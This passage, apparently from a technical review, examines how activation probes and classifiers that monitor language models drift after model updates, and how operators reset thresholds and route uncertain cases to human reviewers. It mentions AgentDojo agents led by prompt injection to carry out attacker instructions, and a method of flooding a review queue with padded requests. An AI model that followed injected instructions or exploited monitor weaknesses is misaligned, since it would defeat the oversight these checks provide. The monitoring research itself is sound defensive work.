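The average false-positive rate can change little while the rate on one kind of harmless prompt rises sharply. Shire and Kim also ran the frozen probes on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain alarming words. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged these prompts about 2.2 times as often, while its rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only a sixth. After Mistral's base-to-instruct update, the flagged share rose from 5.3% to 48.0% at one middle layer.

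Tsatsos's probes also kept their AUROC on successor models, but they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sound harmful. The probes used their default threshold instead of one set for a target rate, so these figures don't isolate the effect of an update. Still, the same study judged the probes reusable, and a reviewer would have to read every flagged prompt.

### Comparing the two phases

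The two phases differ in too many other ways to establish that going from a base model to an instruction-tuned one is the dangerous step, though the failure counts, eight of nine cells against three of nine, suggest it. In Phase 1, the models read the bare prompt, and the probe averaged over all its tokens. In Phase 2, the instruction-tuned models read the prompt in chat format, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. Most Phase 1 cells used Aegis, while Phase 2 used only WildGuardMix. Shire and Kim fixed a rule for choosing the Phase 2 updates in advance, but no written rule survives for Phase 1.

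The results also depend heavily on which position the probe reads. In a repeat of Phase 2 with probes that read only the last token of the chat format, three updates failed open and none failed closed. The repeat also used newly chosen layers, so position may not be the whole cause. Some updates changed more than the weights. The Mistral update that failed open also changed a setting for how the model encodes word positions, and two of the others changed the standard text that precedes a user's prompt.

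A more controlled test gives some support to the idea that the kind of training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the same Mistral base model with LoRA on general instructions (the Alpaca dataset) and on two datasets about safe behaviour. One of the safety datasets contained some of the test prompts, so only the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, can be compared cleanly with Alpaca. After 25 training steps, the worst layer's false-positive rate was about 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF and 1.6 times with Alpaca. Longer training didn't make the damage worse.

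The difference comes from the direction in which training moves the activations of harmless prompts. The average score changes in proportion to the length of the move times the cosine of its angle to the probe's direction. With PKU-SafeRLHF the length was 51 and the cosine 0.041, which gives 2.1. With Alpaca they were 29 and −0.0013, which gives −0.04. Both moves are almost at right angles to the probe's direction, but the PKU-SafeRLHF move is long enough that its small component in that direction still matters. Shire and Kim interpret this as safety training pushing harmless prompts towards the harmful side, though they trained each version only once.

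Shire and Kim say that *The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous paper under review, reports a similar pattern in two other model families. Updates to an already post-trained model moved a frozen threshold less than updates to a base model did.

### Which findings count as tests

Shire and Kim recorded 107 predictions in their own code repository, most of them before the results existed. Of these, 69 held and 24 failed, and in at least 16 of the failures the effect was smaller than predicted. But they chose the cut-offs of 2 and 0.5 after seeing the first Phase 1 scores, and no prediction covers the number of cells that failed. The counts by phase therefore describe these 18 cells and don't test a hypothesis about updates in general.

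The problem also looks smaller in the milder cases under a stricter comparison. Even before an update, a threshold set on 1,000 prompts rarely produces exactly 1% on new ones. Shire and Kim checked whether the frozen threshold missed its target by clearly more than this ordinary error. At the 1% target, it did in only two of the seven Aegis updates, Mistral and Gemma. At a 5% target, it did in six of the seven, because more prompts determine the threshold and the ordinary error is smaller.

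### Two numbers that explain most of the change

A probe's false-positive rate depends only on the scores of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim therefore tested whether the change in the average and the spread of those scores is enough to explain the change in the rate. Their two-moment model takes the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the harmless scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. It then moves every old score $f_{\text{pre}}(x)$ to

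$$\tilde f(x) = \mu_1 + \bigl(f_{\text{pre}}(x) - \mu_0\bigr)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The modelled false-positive rate is the fraction of these moved scores that reach the threshold. The modelled change is this rate divided by the rate before the update, and the actual change is the measured rate after the update divided by the same earlier rate. Shire and Kim average both changes over the five versions of the probe.

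The model counts as right if the two, averaged over the divisions, agree within a factor of 1.5. It can explain a change but not forecast it, because $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ come from the same prompts, scored after the update.

If scores are normally distributed (bell-shaped), a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and one that flags 5% lies 1.64 above it. An upward shift of about 0.7 standard deviations in the scores would therefore raise a fixed threshold's flag rate from 1% to 5%.

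| Change in the harmless scores | A 1% rate becomes | A 5% rate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 0.3 standard deviations | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| Mean up by 1.3 | 15% | 37% |
| Mean down by 0.9 | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| Same mean, spread 25% wider | 3.1% | 9.4% |

The second row is close to the worst Mistral case. If harmful and harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.917 means the average harmful prompt scores 1.96 standard deviations above the average harmless one. The 1% threshold then detects 36% of harmful prompts, or 82% if the update raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations. The measured rates were 40% and 79%.

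The first row shows why a looser target can look safer. A shift of 0.3 more than doubles a 1% false-alarm rate but multiplies a 5% rate by only 1.8. When Shire and Kim repeated the test with a 5% target, only five of the 18 cells failed closed. In the five cells that no longer did, the rate had still risen by factors of 1.6 to 1.8. Reviewers might still notice the shift more at the looser threshold, because it adds about four false alarms per 100 harmless prompts at 5% and about one at 1%.

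The model did well on real scores. Shire and Kim registered its Phase 2 predictions for nine updates at seven layers each, before any test scores existed. The predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the observed rate in 90.5% of the 63 cases, against 73.0% for a version that lets the mean move but keeps the spread fixed. Many of these cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was right in 17 and the fixed-spread version in 9. Changes in spread clearly matter, but roughly a quarter of the large changes in rate need further explanation, such as a change in the shape of the upper tail.

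### Finding the damage without labels

The same idea gives an operator a check that needs only the updated model and the stored harmless prompts that set the threshold. The estimated-rate check computes the mean and standard deviation of their old and new scores and, treating both sets as normal, compares the shares above the threshold $T$:

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\bigr)}{\bar\Phi\bigl((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\bigr)}$$

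where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. The published check averages this ratio over the five probes and raises an alarm if it is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Unlike the two-moment model, it takes its averages from the prompts that set the threshold and has to predict the rate on other prompts.

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 Phase 1 combinations of update, dataset and layer. In an average split of the prompts, about 103 combinations were damaged, meaning the false-positive rate had at least doubled or had fallen to half or less.

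| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule built from Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule found two of the damaged cases. The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the whole distribution of scores before and after an update, caught slightly more damage than the estimate. But it also raised an alarm on almost half of the harmless updates, because scores can change in ways that don't affect the threshold.

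Plain counting did about as well as the formula's estimate, but the estimate helps when few stored prompts are available. With 200 prompts and a 1% target, an operator expects only two scores above the threshold, so the count gives little information, whereas the mean and spread use all 200 scores. In Shire and Kim's test at that size, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting. It was less reliable when damage was mild. For Qwen2.5's update, it found only about one in three of the few damaged layers.

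Comparing the models' internal activations doesn't replace these checks either. The activations of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had a similarity of at least 0.993 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same up to rotation and scale, but the probe's false-positive rate more than tripled.

### Re-setting the threshold

Once an operator knows that the false-positive rate has moved, the simplest repair is to run the stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new 1% threshold from their scores. This requires no labeling and no change to the probe. In the nine Phase 1 cells, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With fresh harmless prompts, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

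Setting a new threshold also removes the extra detection that came with the false alarms. For Mistral on Aegis, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold and 35.1% with the new one. On WildGuardMix, the figures were 71.3%, 89.4% and 62.6%. So Mistral's update made the probe slightly worse at strict thresholds, and changing the threshold can't undo that. In the other seven cells, detection ended close to its old level or above it.

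Re-setting the threshold requires the text of the old prompts, because their old scores don't show how the new model would score them. The prompts also have to resemble the harmless traffic for which the operator set the rate. In *The Base Case*, re-setting the threshold restored the rate only when they did. The operator has to protect the stored prompts from tampering, because anyone who can add to them can move the new threshold. A new threshold corrects the scores at only one point, so an operator who uses two cut-offs or reads the scores as probabilities would need to remap the whole range of scores.

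Setting the threshold from live traffic instead of stored prompts can fail when the share of harmful prompts changes. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the share of all traffic above the threshold constant. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the traffic above the threshold. The false-positive rate dropped to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target, and the probe detected only about 20% to 32% of harmful prompts.

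A second method recomputes the average and spread of each activation, which the probe uses to standardise its input. The false-positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target when these were recomputed from a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts on the updated model, and 5 to 24 times its target when they were recomputed from live traffic. The probe was trained with zero at the midpoint between the two classes. Recomputing from traffic that is 99% harmless moves zero to about the average harmless prompt, which raises the scores of harmless prompts.

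### Why realignment leaves the rate wrong

Realignment, which maps the new activations back towards the old ones, repaired the AUROC of every stale probe in Duan's tests. Shire and Kim fitted such maps on stored prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. They tried two kinds of map on the Phase 1 cells, the Phase 2 updates and their own nine fine-tuned models. AUROC stayed within Duan's limits every time, but the frozen probes had already met those limits without realignment.

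With a ridge map, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes map, which can rotate and shift the activations but not stretch them, it was off by that much in 6 of 9 Phase 1 cases, 4 of 9 Phase 2 cases and 3 of 9 fine-tuned models.

A map that recovers the order of the prompts can still get the spread of their scores slightly wrong. Ridge penalties, for example, tend to shrink scores toward their average. If a ridge map restores the right average but pulls every score 15% closer to it, the order of the prompts doesn't change, but the old threshold now lies 2.74 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.33. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.3%. The evidence that shrinkage causes the error is mixed, because a registered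 prediction about how much each map would shrink the scores failed. For the Procrustes maps, though, the two-moment model was always within a factor of 1.5 of the realigned false-positive rate, so most of the remaining error there was again in the average and spread. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate, and can then reset the threshold.

### Thresholds that miss without an update

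A threshold can also miss its target when the model stays the same. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set thresholds for probes on one set of cases, then applied them unchanged to new cases from the same frozen model. One test used AgentDojo, which exposes an AI agent to prompt injection through the software tools it uses. The probe read the agent's activations just after the agent had seen the attacker's instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out.

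Gao ran each case ten times and counted one false alarm for the case if the probe flagged any run in which the agent behaved safely. Counting by case raises the false alarm rate because each safe run is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe flags each safe run independently with 5% probability, it raises at least one false alarm in about 40% of cases with ten safe runs.

The probe's threshold was set on 100 harmless cases to limit false alarms to 10%, but the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 new cases (18.7%). A version that also used the visible text had a false alarm rate of 20.0%. If the old and new cases had come from the same source, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The new cases used different tasks, so even an ordinary change of workload can push false alarms past the limit. In two other tests, on high-stakes requests and on predicting refusals,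 the probes stayed under their limits.

In the AgentDojo test, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual runs, but at a threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the attack. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 such cases and labels the result as too thinly supported, but a high AUROC can accompany a threshold that misses every attack. Suppose 3 of 100 harmless cases score above every attack and the other 97 score below every attack. The AUROC is 0.97, but a threshold at the second-highest harmless score misses every attack.

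Training for a high AUROC can lower the detection rate at a given false-positive limit. In an exploratory run on the refusal data, Gao trained a probe to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. The same approach made detection worse at the 5% limit.

Gao's most practical contribution concerns how many harmless cases a threshold needs. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most $\alpha$, even the strictest possible threshold, the highest harmless score, requires a number of independent cases $m$ of at least

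$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. In a fourth test, on an agent that operates a web browser, Gao had only 23 harmless cases and so set no threshold at either limit. Without a threshold, the probe raised no alarms, and Gao warns against reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero.

The same math applies when an operator resets a threshold after an update. With 1,000 stored prompts, a threshold at the tenth-highest score gives a rate of about 1% on average, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.6%. To bring that bound below 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about the fifth-highest score and accept a lower detection rate. The bound holds only if the stored prompts are independent and come from the same source as later traffic. It also applies only to the model that scored them, so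 the operator needs to recalculate it after each update.

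## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

A review threshold limits which cases the classifier decides alone. Operators commonly set it in one of two ways. Under a fixed-probability rule, people review every case with a confidence below a set value, such as 0.90. Under a fixed-budget rule, they review the cases with the lowest confidence, up to the share that staff can handle, such as one case in five.

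### Where the thresholds come from

Chow (1957), in work on machines that read printed characters, gave a cost to each possible outcome: a correct reading, a wrong one and a refusal to read. A second paper by Chow, in 1970, set out the best rule for refusing, now called Chow's rule. Let $w_c$ be the cost of a correct automatic decision, $w_e$ the cost of a wrong one and $w_r$ the cost of a review. If the system decides alone and is right with probability $p$, the average cost is $p\,w_c + (1-p)\,w_e$. A review is cheaper when this exceeds $w_r$, which gives

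$$1 - p > \frac{w_r - w_c}{w_e - w_c}$$

Suppose a correct decision costs nothing, a review costs $2 and an error costs $20. The ratio of review cost to error cost is 0.10, so people should review every case with a confidence below 0.90. If an error costs $200, the threshold rises to 0.99. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the review cost can differ from case to case, so an operator can set a higher threshold for cases that are quick to check.

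*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 0.80, a case goes through automatically whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so miscalibration does harm only when it moves a case across the threshold. This requirement is a little weaker than the one in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), which objects that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, and that they never are in practice.

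*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three goals: the lowest total cost, the highest coverage at a given selective risk, and the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. It proves that the best strategy has the same form for all three, accepting cases whose expected loss is below some cut-off and rejecting those above it. When the goal is the lowest cost, the cut-off equals the cost of a review, so the scores have to be on the right scale. When coverage is given, as it is with a fixed review budget, the cut-off depends on the mix of cases, and any score that puts the cases in the right order is enough.

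### What miscalibration does to each rule

The earlier example of doubled and halved logits shows what the first rule risks for the operator with the $2 reviews. Doubling lets through cases that the classifier gets right only three times in four, which cost $5 each on average instead of $2 for a review. Halving sends cases with a true probability of 0.95 to a reviewer, which costs $2 each instead of an average of $1. Underconfidence can waste at most the price of a review on a case, but overconfidence can waste nearly the full cost of an error.

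Neither change affects a fixed-budget rule, because the cases stay in the same order. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, a team that always reviewed the 2,000 least confident would still have caught 400 errors after the scores rose, instead of 160.

That protection is limited because cases usually arrive one at a time, so the operator has to turn "the least confident fifth" into a cut-off computed from recent scores. If nobody recomputes the cut-off after an update, the budget rule becomes a fixed threshold with the same weakness. With a budget, the review queue also stays the same length if the classifier starts making twice as many errors, so the operator can't detect a loss of accuracy from the queue's length.

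With three or more classes, a change of temperature can also reorder the cases. The table shows the confidence for two sets of logits.

| Logits | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2.8 | Temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1.9, −10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

If the staff can review only one of these cases, they get the first at temperature 1 and the second at temperature 10. At low temperatures, confidence depends mostly on the gap between the top class and the runner-up, which is 0.1 in the first case and 2 in the second. At high temperatures, it depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all the logits, so the first case has higher confidence because its third logit is very low. The order flips at a temperature of about 2.8, close to what RoBERTa needed on two of the unfamiliar datasets in Desai and Durrett's tests.

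### Crash reports involving dementia

*Toward Auditable and Calibrated AI for Dementia-Related Crash Severity Prediction* (Chhetri, Baitullah and Das, 2026) applies the fixed-budget rule to a three-class classifier. The researchers collected 4,781 Texas crash reports in which the police narrative indicated that someone involved had dementia. The classifier predicts whether the crash caused no injury, a minor or moderate injury, or a severe one, meaning death or an incapacitating injury. Officers write the narrative after the crash, so it can reveal the outcome, for example by naming a hospital, and the researchers masked such phrases.

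Their classifier averages the probabilities of two models, one reading the structured fields, such as speed limit and weather, and the other reading the narrative. Temperature scaling then lowered its ECE from 0.089 to 0.033 on 718 test records. The predicted classes did not change, so accuracy stayed at 58.4%. The researchers ranked the records by corrected confidence and withheld the lowest 10%, 20% or 30% for review. The table gives the results, with the numbers of missed cases calculated from the reported rates. A severe case counts as missed if the classifier puts it in one of the two milder classes.

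| Coverage | Sent for review | Severe cases sent for review | Severe cases left to the classifier | Missed among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 73 | 45 |
| 90% | 72 | 7 | 66 | 41 |
| 80% | 144 | 16 | 57 | 36 |
| 70% | 215 | 25 | 48 | 29 |

The macro-F1 score, which averages F1 over the three classes, rose on the records left to the classifier, from 0.522 at full coverage to 0.560 at 80% and 0.573 at 70%. Confidence therefore picked out some of the errors, but it did little to find the worst ones, which were missed severe cases. At 80% coverage, reviewers would see 9 of the 45 missed severe cases, the same number they would see on average in a random fifth of the records. At 70% coverage they would see 16, compared with 13 or 14 in a random sample of the same size.

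Chhetri and colleagues say calibration made confidence more reliable for deciding which records to defer. Their results can't show this, because they never ran the queue on the uncorrected scores. Temperature scaling can change which records a fixed-budget queue selects only by reordering them, and they don't report whether it did. The lower ECE would matter more to a rule that defers every record below a fixed confidence, which they didn't test. With a threshold of 0.90, that rule would send more than half of the records to review, since the average confidence was about 0.60.

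The class probabilities may also be less reliable than the ECE suggests. Chhetri and colleagues assigned a penalty to each type of mistake and tried a rule that picks the class with the lowest expected penalty. When they raised the penalty for missing a severe case, this rule incurred a 9.5% higher penalty than picking the most likely class. If the probabilities were right, its penalty should have been lower on average. One plausible reason is that the narrative model's training gave extra weight to rare classes, which tends to inflate their probabilities. The ECE covers only the probability of the predicted class, so it would mostly miss this.

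In the same study, Gemma, a general-purpose language model prompted without further training, found more of the severe cases despite much worse calibration (an ECE of 0.192), missing 27 of 73. It labelled about 146 records severe, and 46 of them were. Reviewing just those records would take about as much work as reviewing the calibrated classifier's 144 least confident records. With perfect reviewers, an agency would miss 27 severe cases that way, compared with 36 using the calibrated classifier. With so few severe cases the gap could partly be chance, but it suggests choosing which records to review by the error that matters most.

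### Whether calibration and review pull apart

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* seems to provide evidence against this, since temperature scaling didn't improve review there. The study trains a network to label each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, and sends uncertain pixels for review. It measures uncertainty by how much the network's answers differ, either over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off or over six flipped and rotated copies of the image. When a quarter of each image's pixels went to review, the error rate among the rest fell from 6.6% to 3.8% with the first measure and from 6.4% to 1.3% with the second.

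Temperature scaling left the AUROC of both measures unchanged, at 0.722 and 0.881, and slightly raised the ECE, from 0.035 to 0.043 and 0.039. The ranking didn't change because the review rules order pixels mainly by disagreement, which the temperature doesn't affect, and because the temperature can't reorder the probabilities when there are only two classes. The ECE was already low, and only four images were available to fit the temperature. The result supports only the conclusion that a two-class system that reviews a fixed share of cases gains nothing from temperature scaling. It isn't evidence that a system with a fixed-probability rule can skip calibration.

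A calibrated classifier's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low, so the paper's broader claim that calibration and review contradict each other is wrong. If such a classifier gives half its cases a confidence of 0.99 and the other half 0.70, 97% of its errors are in the less confident half, and reviewing that half would catch nearly all of them.

Sending a fixed share of cases to review works poorly when confidence scores rank the cases badly. In a separate test of the retinal network, a rule that deferred a fixed share of each image's pixels lowered the error rate among the remaining pixels by 46% on clean photographs, but by only 8% after the researcher added mild noise and blur.

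### When one error costs more than another

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested review rules on a classifier that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. In their main scenario, one review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. With perfect reviewers, these costs require two different confidence thresholds. A day predicted to be safe should go to review if the chance of error is above 1/100, but a day predicted to be warm only if the chance is above 1/3.

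Ranking the cases by confidence has the same defect. Suppose the staff can check only one of two days. The classifier calls the first safe, with a 4% chance of error, and the second warm, with a 45% chance of error. Reviewing the first saves 4 − 1 = 3 units on average, and reviewing the second saves 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. The staff should therefore review the first day, even though the classifier is more confident about it. Yu and colleagues prove that, when the number of reviews is limited, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving.

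This ranking depends on calibration, unlike a ranking by confidence. If an update doubles the logits, the first day's chance of error appears to fall from 4% to 0.17%, so reviewing it seems to lose money. The second day's chance of error appears to fall only from 45% to 40%, and that day now ranks first. With a fixed review budget, a uniform change in the logits leaves the choice of cases unaffected only if all errors cost about the same.

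Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule, applied to the classifier's own confidence, with a separate model that estimates the chance of error from six signals. The separate model ranked errors slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost 0.567 units a day against 0.416 for Chow's rule. It had to identify where the chance of error reached 1% after training on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 98 of them. When the classifier was deliberately made overconfident, Chow's rule cost 1.478 units a day, more than reviewing all the days, while the separate model cost 0.566.

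The separate model's advantage on badly calibrated classifiers probably comes mostly from recalibration. Across 12 other classifiers, a simple correction based only on confidence and the predicted class did about as well as using all six signals. An operator whose confidence scores have drifted should therefore try recalibrating them before building a separate model.

### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

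Both rules rely on errors having low confidence, which is often not true for unfamiliar cases. When Yu and colleagues moved the river classifier to ten other measuring stations, its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%, but Chow's rule sent only 8.2% to 35.6% of days to review.

Their safeguard checks how far each day's measurements are from the training data. If the distance is greater than for 95% of the training days, the system sets the estimated chance of error to at least 50%. Every day at every new station exceeded the limit, so the system sent every day to reviewers, at a cost of exactly 1 unit a day. With perfect reviewers, this was the lowest-cost policy at eight of the ten stations. Reviewing everything protects against the classifier's errors, but the system no longer selects which cases to review, and few operators could staff it for long. When the researchers forced every policy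 to review exactly half of the days, with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, the safeguarded system cost 1.773 units a day, only 5% less than no review.

*Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) studies confident errors in screening web requests for attacks. A fast classifier sees every request and either closes it or escalates it to a slower reviewer, which may be a person or a larger model. The researchers held out one family of attacks at a time from training, recalibration and threshold setting. Their main example was path traversal, in which a request tries to reach files outside the folder it is allowed to access.

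ModernBERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the other attack families, gave 37% to 60% of path traversal attacks a probability of being an attack below 0.05, depending on the training run. A rule that closes every request below 0.05 would let all of those through. Setting the threshold to escalate 5% of harmless traffic worked somewhat better, but ModernBERT still closed 19% to 50% of the attacks. When the training data included path traversal, it escalated 99.8% of the same attacks. Recalibration can't help because the operator can fit it only on the known families, where the scores already look right.

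Jev and Clef, a similar model from Cloudflare, escalated at least 97.6% of every attack family at the same 5% setting. Neither had trained on the operator's data, but their training data may have included these public attacks. The study also tried a distance check similar to Yu and colleagues'. Adding a measure of each request's distance from the training data raised ModernBERT's escalation of path traversal from 81% to 87% in one run.

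### Whether the reviewers get it right

Sending errors to reviewers helps only if the reviewers correct them, and none of these four studies tested that with people. Chhetri and colleagues assigned no outcome to the deferred crashes, the retinal study involved no clinicians, and Kisielewicz and colleagues counted an attack as escalated whether or not the reviewer would recognise it. Yu and colleagues simulated reviewers by reversing a random share of their decisions, which at least shows how accurate reviewers have to be.

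Review improves accuracy only if

$$a > \text{the classifier's accuracy on the cases sent for review}$$

where $a$ is the reviewer's accuracy on those cases. For the separate model's queue on the Columbia River, the break-even point was 93%. The simulation agreed. Without review, the decisions were 92.7% accurate. With reviewers who were right 90% of the time, accuracy fell to 91.3%, and with reviewers who were right 95% of the time, it rose to 93.6%.

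The break-even point is so high because the classifier was right on most of the days in the queue. Under the reported costs, a safe prediction goes to review at a 1% chance of error, so reviewers see many correct ones. Those costs also imply that the days left to the classifier contained about 51 errors, practically all of them low-cost false alarms. A reviewer with accuracy below 93% can still be worth paying for if they catch high-cost misses, so an operator facing unequal error costs should compare costs instead of accuracy.

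Reviewer errors also change which cases are worth sending. If $c_h$ is the price of a review, $c_{FN}$ and $c_{FP}$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, and $\hat p$ is the probability that the day is warm, a review costs on average

$$c_h + (1-a)\bigl(\hat p\,c_{FN} + (1-\hat p)\,c_{FP}\bigr)$$

Suppose a classifier calls a day warm, and the day has a 60% chance of being warm. Accepting the prediction gives an average loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 units, while a perfect review gives a loss of 1, so the day goes to review. But a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will sometimes call a warm day safe, which raises the average loss from a review to about 4.1. With that reviewer, the system should keep its own answer.

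The same effect shrinks the benefit in the example of 10,000 cases, which assumed perfect reviewers. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time, on correct and incorrect predictions alike. Before the confidence scores rose, reviewers would correct 360 of the 400 errors in the queue but change 160 of the 1,600 correct answers to wrong ones. That would leave 440 errors in total, compared with 240 with perfect reviewers. With the shorter queue, the total would be 530 instead of 480.

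Real reviewers probably don't err at random. If the cases that are hard for the classifier are also hard for them, they will be less accurate on the queue than on ordinary cases. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions, and the audit should use cases from the queue. Reviewers who see the classifier's answer first may also just confirm it. Chhetri and colleagues cite earlier research on people who rely too much on automated advice.

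### How many cases the reviewers can take

When traffic is heavy, escalating even a small share of requests can create too much work for reviewers. Kisielewicz and colleagues consider a web service that receives ten million requests a day, of which 10,000 are attacks. Escalating 5% of the harmless requests would send about 500,000 a day to the slow tier. At one minute each, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours a day. Even if the queue contained 98% of the attacks, only about one in 50 requests in it would be an attack.

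A smaller review budget keeps the queue manageable but requires the classifier to rank requests much more accurately. When Kisielewicz and colleagues limited escalation to 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day for a service that receives 10 million of them, Jev still escalated 82% to 97% of each unfamiliar attack family. One ModernBERT model escalated only 6% of path traversal attacks at this limit, compared with 81% when the limit was 5%.

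An attacker can also fill the queue on purpose. The researchers added about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters to harmless requests, and Clef escalated 97% of them. About ten of these requests a second would fill a slow tier that can handle ten a second, compared with about 200 ordinary ones. Blocking requests of that length would stop the attack but also block 7% of the genuine requests in their recorded traffic.

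## Keeping scores comparable from one release to the next

Many operators send text to a provider's classifier and compare the score it returns with a threshold, and the provider can replace the model at any time. OpenAI's moderation service returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harmful content, and its guide suggests human-review queues as one use for the scores. The guide also says that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Customers would have to do that recalibration themselves.

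A faulty release can do more harm than an intended upgrade. According to OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the service was already giving wrong scores when OpenAI posted its first notice on 19 September 2023. It recovered about 31 hours later, after OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The notices don't give the size or direction of the errors. A customer who scored the same few hundred stored texts every day could have measured both.

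### The same texts, scored twice

The best evidence on how much a provider's scores can change comes from Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a set of about 100,000 web sentences in February 2023. The set's creators had scored them with Perspective before September 2020 and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation.

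At the usual threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%). About 10,000 prompts fell below the threshold, and only 232 rose above it. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, 5,228 still did after rescoring. An operator who reviewed everything above 0.75 would have had a queue almost four fifths smaller, although the texts were identical. The comparison has no new human labels, so it doesn't show whether the new scores were more accurate or just lower.

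Mixing old and new scores also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored each model's outputs when it added the model, so different models had scores from different versions of Perspective. Only about six months after the benchmark started, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models at once. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place with the same outputs.

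Perspective's maintainers announced some updates but warned that they couldn't announce all of them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a control set of texts, rescore it whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control scores have changed. An operator can likewise rescore a stored set of harmless cases and then reset the threshold, as after an update to a model that a probe reads.

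Soon that won't be enough for Perspective's customers. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after 31 December 2026 and that customers will get no direct help with migration. They will have to move every threshold set on its scores to another classifier, where 0.5 may mean something different. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who used the service as a measuring instrument.

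### Fixing what a score means

A provider could save its customers this work by giving each score a fixed meaning and converting every new model's output to that scale. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes this for security detectors at Cisco, which engineers retrain often because attacks change quickly. Berlin ties the score to the false-positive rate because it depends only on harmless traffic, which changes slowly.

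| Published score | Share of harmless cases at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100% |
| 0.10 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% |
| 0.85 | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001% |
| 1.00 | 0% |

Between two rows, the score moves in a straight line with the logarithm of the rate. For a rate $p$ between the rates $p_a$ and $p_b$, with scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, the published score is

$$s = s_a + (s_b - s_a)\,\frac{\log_{10} p_a - \log_{10} p}{\log_{10} p_a - \log_{10} p_b}$$

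A score of 0.40 is halfway between 0.30 and 0.50, so it corresponds to a rate of $10^{-2.5}$, or about 0.32%. An operator could apply several rules to the same scale, such as sending every case above 0.10 for a closer look, raising an alert above 0.30 and blocking above 0.50.

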